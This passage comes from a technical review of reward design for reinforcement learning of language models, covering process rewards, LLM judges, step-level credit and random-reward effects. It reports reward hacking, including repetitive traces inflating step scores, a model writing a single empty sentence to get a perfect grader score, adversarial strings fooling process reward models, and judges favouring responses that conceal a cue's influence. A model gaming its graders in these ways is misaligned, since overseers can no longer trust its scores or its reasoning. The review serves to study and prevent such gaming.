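These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks. The blended sum, which added the step scores to the reward, did worse than answer-only GRPO every time. The model learned to write long, repetitive traces that raised its average step score. The grader came from the Qwen family, which may be why the sum hurt the Llama model most. The version of PROF that also filters wrong answers by score slightly lowered the Llama model's accuracy as well.

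The sum may have had an unfortunate weight. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives the usual form of this blend as

R = w × (average step score) + (1 − w) × R_answer,

and Ye and colleagues set the process weight to 0.8. In this form, a wrong answer with an average step score of 0.9 earns 0.72, and a right answer with an average of 0.6 earns 0.68. A sum with a lower weight might have held up better. Process-heavy sums don't always fail, either. One with a process weight of 0.9 beat answers alone in the tests by Palandye and colleagues, whose comparison with a reference solution is harder to exploit than a learned grader's opinion.

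Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 8% of the trained GRPO model's correct answers and 6% of the trained PROF model's. The base model's rate was 26.28%, but that figure comes from a different sample, so the size of the drop is approximate. Answer-only training still seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning by itself, as Wen and colleagues would predict, and the filter removed a little more.

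### Giving each step its own credit

The methods so far give a whole rollout one verdict, even though a lucky answer often contains some good steps and a wrong answer often contains many. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the advantage of each step, using a verifier to check whether the step rests on the evidence the question requires. If the rollout's advantage is positive, supported steps get all of it and unsupported steps get only a fraction α. If the advantage is negative, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get only a fraction α of it. The best setting was α = 0.

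In the guessed train answer, the remark about regional trains would then get 0 instead of +1.73. FaithRL withholds the reward for an unsupported step but does not penalize it. The rule covers only reasoning steps, so the words of the guessed answer may still be rewarded. If a trace reaches a wrong answer through a single faulty step, only that step is penalized.

FaithRL also changes the outcome reward. If the untrained model is right with frequency x and wrong with frequency y, the reward is y for a right answer, −x for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". For a strong model, the penalty for a wrong answer is therefore larger than the reward for a right one. GRPO's normalisation cancels these values unless some rollouts in the group abstain.

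Gui and colleagues tested the parts on questions that require several documents, some with a necessary document missing. The figures are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New outcome reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step credit only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Step credit alone lowered correctness by five points. Combining the two parts halved the wrong answers with almost no loss of correctness. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correct answers even rose, from 80.7% to 84.3%, while wrong answers fell from 16.1% to 9.8%.

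During training, the share of the Qwen model's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, but it barely changed under GRPO. Gui and colleagues also report that supported steps within correct answers to school mathematics problems rose from 52.3% to 68.3%, and take this as a sign that the gains did not come from lucky guesses. The breakdown suggests that these last two figures are shares of all steps. If so, they would rise with accuracy anyway, and accuracy was 14.6 points higher.

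Nie and colleagues, who also named their method FaithRL, go further and penalise unsupported sentences even when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, they penalise the whole trace. To soften this, they cut a trace at its first unsupported sentence and let the model try again from there, so a good beginning gets another chance to lead to a right answer.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) scales the step reward with how easy the question has become. In a right answer, each correct thought gains r and each incorrect one loses r. The value of r grows with the group's accuracy, from 0 when every answer is wrong to a maximum α when every answer is right. In a wrong answer, only the thoughts that caused the error lose reward, so the sound reasoning in a nearly correct answer is not penalized.

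The idea is to let the model find right answers first and clean up its reasoning afterwards. The reasoning reward is strongest in groups where every answer is right, where an answer-only reward gives no signal. But at 25% accuracy, as in the train example, r is only α/4 if it grows linearly. A lucky answer to a hard question therefore gets little correction until the model has mostly learned to answer that question, and by then the guess may have become a habit.

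### The same guess under each method

The table shows what happens to the guessed answer in two groups. The hard group has one derivation, one guess and six wrong answers, and the easy group has six derivations, one guess and one wrong answer. In the last column, one of the hard group's wrong answers has a sound trace. The table assumes a grader that makes no mistakes. The row for Faithful GRPO also assumes a single quality term at its starting weight of 1, on which wrong answers score zero.

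| Method | Guess, hard group | Guess, easy group | Sound trace, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.73 | +0.38 | −0.58, like any wrong answer |
| Sum, quality at half weight | +1.24 | −0.50 | +0.23 |
| Product of answer and quality | −0.38 | −1.73 | −0.38, like any wrong answer |
| Faithful GRPO | +1.35 | −1.35 | −0.96, like any wrong answer |
| Causal Process Reward | +1.21 | −0.54 | −0.32, against −0.61 for other wrong answers |
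| Groupwise Ranking Reward | +0.50 | −0.98 | −0.50, like any wrong answer |
| PROF, keeping four of eight | +1.00 | Dropped | Dropped, or −1.00 |
| FaithRL, α = 0 | 0 on unsupported steps, +1.73 on others | 0 on unsupported steps, +0.38 on others | 0 on supported steps, −0.58 on others |

In the easy group, every method that scores reasoning stops reinforcing the guess, at least in its unsupported steps. In the hard group, only the full product discourages the guess. Faithful GRPO could also do this, but only if its quality weight rose to about 4.6, close to the maximum of 5.

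The only formula that reliably penalises lucky answers is also the closest to the product that did worst in Kancheti and colleagues' experiment. I don't think that result counts against gates in general, because the product also rewarded boxes that accompanied wrong answers and its judge was a language model. A strict gate makes most sense when the checker almost never errs, as with a proof checker or an exact comparison of cited evidence, and the model already produces some sound solutions. When the judge is fallible, the evidence favours separate normalisation or a ranking of right answers, although both still give a lucky answer to a hard question a positive advantage.

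## Whether better explanation scores mean less guessing

The comparison of formulas assumed a grader that makes no mistakes, but real graders do make them. Training raises whatever score the grader gives, so a higher explanation score can have three causes. On the train question, the model may have started dividing 150 by 2.5 instead of relying on the usual speed of regional trains. It may still choose 60 because that is the usual speed, but add the division as a justification. Or it may write something that only resembles a derivation, and the grader accepts it.

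A higher explanation score alone does not show that a model guesses less. Suppose 40% of a model's right answers are guesses with unsound traces, and a judge accepts 95% of sound traces and 20% of unsound ones. The judge then accepts 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65% of the right answers. Suppose this rises to 80% after training. Guesses may have fallen from 40% to 20% of the right answers. But the model could also be guessing as often as before and either attaching sound derivations to half of its guesses or writing unsound traces that the judge accepts 57.5% of the time.

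A model that attaches a sound derivation to a correct guess is still guessing, but its answer no longer meets the definition of a lucky right answer, because the trace supports it. No sound derivation leads to a wrong answer, so the problem reappears when the model guesses wrong.

### Graders that reward the look of reasoning

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen, first by editing existing solutions. Rewording a solution barely changed its score, which is the desired behavior. Adding a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Skywork's by only 0.15. Attaching the solution to an unrelated question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.32 and Skywork's by 0.20. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as better at detecting such a mismatch, but these averages do not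 support that.

They then searched for 100-token strings that would raise the score of a flawed solution. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". On eight solutions not used in the search, the strings raised the average score given by a small Skywork grader from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack mostly failed on a larger Skywork grader and failed completely on the Qwen grader.

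That resistance did not last under training. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, with the grader's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork grader, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen grader, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. This grader scores a solution by its worst step, so the sentence received a perfect score because it contained no mathematics that could be wrong.

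The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions, without changing the mathematics, to see what the Skywork grader had rewarded. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from style. The researchers attribute the other 57% to content. But the model got hardly any of its training problems right, so that content is unlikely to have been sound reasoning either.

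The problems were far too hard for the model, and the reward did not include an answer check. A combined reward should do better, because an empty solution would fail that check and a gate could then withhold the grader's score too. But a gate would not stop a model from writing an impressive justification for a correct guess.

Judges can also penalise a response for being honest about what influenced it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, collected responses in which a cue, such as a professor's opinion, had changed a model's answer. They compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, where only one admitted the cue's influence. GPT-4o rated each response separately for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that did not admit the influence scored higher 63% to 71% of the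 time, depending on the model.

GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the graders that developers use in training. Some of the prompts also told the model not to be swayed by the cue, so answering honestly meant admitting to breaking an instruction, but the preference remained for cues without such an instruction. Chua and Evans suggest that this kind of grading may partly explain why DeepSeek's chat model V3 admitted the professor's influence only 7% of the time. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and trained mainly to give correct answers, admitted it 59% of the time. More generally, training pressure on the content of a trace can change the text without changing the behaviour.

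### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that supply training rewards. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a grader accepts bad responses at a rate a and rejects good ones at a rate b, and its errors are otherwise random, the useful part of the reward shrinks by a factor of

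J = 1 − a − b.

For the panel of judges that Ren and colleagues used, J would be 1 − 0.39 − 0.17 = 0.44. Its reward would give less than half the signal of a perfect grader but would still push training in the right direction. Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one of the reviewed studies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.9% on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 72.0% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

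The formula no longer applies when a model can learn to trigger the checker's error. In another study, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. When a trick of this kind worked only half the time, the model did not learn it.

Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is to reward valid reasoning, an answer check is wrong whenever it rewards a right answer with flawed steps. Adding a judge can correct that error, but the model can then exploit the judge's own errors.

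A small experiment suggests that a wrong answer is more likely to spread if it is accepted on many questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication questions with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted responses. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one question. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every question, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. The network uses the same parameters for all the questions, so accepting a wrong answer on one question makes it more likely on the others, while rejecting it makes it less likely.

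A model may learn to exploit a judge's bias toward style more easily than it learns any particular guess. A phrase that makes any reasoning trace sound careful could raise scores on thousands of questions, while a remark about the speed of regional trains helps with very few.

Measuring the results with a different judge helps, but less than one might expect. According to the review, nine leading judge models make such similar mistakes that together they provide about as much information as two independent judges. In another study, models trained with a reasoning judge learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers treated as the standard. A judge's accuracy can also change as the model it judges improves. One checker without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

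### A bonus that created a new shortcut

An added reward term can cause new problems even without a judge. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with conditions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers in the reply. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for meeting the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used in training, rated the quality of the replies from 1 to 10.

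The model met the conditions 41% of the time after training, compared with 22% before, but the average quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Replies shrank from 485 tokens to 152, because the model met the condition and wrote little else. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a bonus for replies that would be a likely response to the request without its conditions:

bonus = 0.1 × exp(average log-probability of the reply's tokens).

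The untrained model supplied the probabilities, and only replies that met at least one condition could earn the bonus. Training raised the average log-probability from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91. Replies averaged 1,677 tokens and were full of repetition, which raises the log-probability because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Only 18% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens were distinct, down from 71%.

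The bonus did not cause all of the fall from 3.98 to 1.91, since most of it also occurred without the bonus. The bonus replaced one shortcut, very short replies, with another. It was also small: at these average probabilities, it rose from about 0.02 to about 0.05, while meeting all the conditions earned 1. But once every reply in a group meets the conditions, GRPO's normalisation gives even these small differences full weight.

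Yoon and colleagues solved the problem by limiting the bonus. They had the untrained model answer the request once with its conditions and once without them, and used the probabilities of these two replies as a lower and an upper limit. A reply whose probability fell between the limits earned a fixed bonus. A reply above the upper limit lost its whole reward, including the part for meeting the conditions. After training, the model's replies scored 4.01 for quality and met the conditions 29% of the time.

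### Improvement from random rewards

Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct-answer reward with increasingly poor substitutes. The table shows the gains on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
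| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from coin-toss rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so common behaviour can increase by more than rare behaviour. This model reasoned in Python code that it never ran in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards.

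Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to between 90% and 100% would have added only 8 to 12 points. That is about half of the 21.4-point gain, so something else must have improved as well.

The poor rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Even in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's training data was collected. The poor rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while the correct-answer reward did clearly better.

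Later studies disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, where the model had already seen the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. Gupta and Joshi cite as a sign of contamination that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

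In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither clipping nor contamination is enough to explain the gains from random rewards. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, and they found gains in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue instead that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes few wrong answers.

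Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested successive versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic problems. Random rewards began to help only with versions from the later part of its original training, which used more specialised data. They also trained two versions on identical responses with identical random rewards. Depending on which version had written the responses, the later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Since the responses were the same, their quality cannot explain the difference, and the cause is still unsettled. The best runs reached up to 80% accuracy, far above the average.

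This matters for combined rewards because Qwen models appear in 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review. When a Qwen model improves after a developer adds a faithfulness term, the term may have taught it to reason better, or the extra training may have strengthened a useful habit.

Comparing the result with an answer-only run removes only part of the doubt, because a judge adds updates that the answer-only run does not make, even if the judge's scores are noise. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how misleading the comparison can be. Agents learned simulated household tasks while also training to predict what they would observe next. In one matched comparison, they succeeded 68.6% of the time with the real observations as targets and 78.8% on average with shuffled or random ones. A control with the same amount of computation but no targets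 reached 48.6%, so the gain from adding prediction did not depend on having the correct targets. Prediction was a separate training objective in these runs, not a reward. When Wang used it as a reward with GRPO's usual normalisation, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

But the content of a reasoning score can matter. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) compares training a model on rubric scores with training it on random numbers between 0 and 1. The rubric scores steadily improved the model's mathematics, while the random numbers did not and led to sudden drops in accuracy. Neither run rewarded correct answers, so the comparison does not show what the rubric would add to an answer reward.

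### A test that could separate the three cases

A decisive test would train three copies of the same model: one on answers alone, one on answers plus the real explanation term, and one on answers plus the same term with its scores shuffled. The scores should be shuffled among the right answers to each question, and separately among the wrong ones. They would keep their spread and their relationship to correctness, but would no longer show which traces are better. On the train question, where a judge's score with equal weight gave the derivation an advantage of +2.33 and the guess +0.90, shuffling would give each about +1.6 on average. If only one sampled answer to a question were right, it would have to swap scores with a right answer to another question.

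The copies also need equal computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model credit for each section of its reasoning, based on how much that section raised the chance of a right answer. They estimated this chance by having the model finish the solution several times from each of five points. After the same number of updates, accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with answer-only GRPO, but the extra attempts used 91% of all generated tokens. Accuracy was 7.8 points lower at equal training time and 14.3 points lower at equal numbers of tokens. A judge uses a different amount of computation, but the comparison should still account for it. The test also needs several runs of each copy and at least one model from outside the Qwen family.

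A judge from another model family, with no role in the training or in writing its rubrics, would score the right answers from all three copies. Human experts would grade a sample without knowing which copy had written each trace. They would need to grade roughly 1,400 right answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one people found in the miracle-steps study (38% against 33% flawed).

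Finally, the copies would answer questions on which guessing fails. Wang and colleagues, who proposed SignBalance, estimate that random guesses could account for 30.1% of a small model's correct rollouts on one four-option mathematics test and 22.8% on another, but none on open-answer tests. Open answers do not rule out memory or shortcuts, so the test needs three kinds of question:

- **Altered problems** change the numbers or conditions so that a memorised answer is wrong. A model that recalls an answer nine times in ten and one that derives it nine times in ten look equally accurate until this happens.
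- **Paired cases** give credit only if the model gets both versions right, such as a flawed function and its repair.
- **Misleading cues** point to a wrong answer. The test should record how often the model follows the cue, as well as whether it admits doing so.

The table shows what each case predicts for the copy with the real term, compared with the copy with the shuffled term.

| What changed | Score from the training judge | Score from the unused judge | Right answers that experts consider sound | Accuracy where guessing fails |
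|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses less | Higher | Higher | More | Higher |
| It guesses as often but justifies its guesses better | Higher | Higher | More | Same |
| It has learned to fool the judge | Higher | Possibly higher | Same | Same |

A model that can abstain might guess less without becoming more accurate, so the test should count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

Several studies meet some of these conditions. Kancheti and colleagues used separate judges for training and evaluation, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) scored its final answers with two other judges that were not given the training rubric. VulAgentRL used paired cases, and the tests of CRoS included misleading hints and unfamiliar puzzles. Mang and colleagues had people label right answers from both of their models, although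 the same Gemini model wrote the rubrics and judged the main results. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked its judge against human annotators. *From Absolute to Relative* comes closest to testing a shuffled term, because it randomly ranked right answers against each other and did the same for wrong answers, but it measured only accuracy. None of these studies combines a shuffled term, expert grading and questions on which guessing fails.
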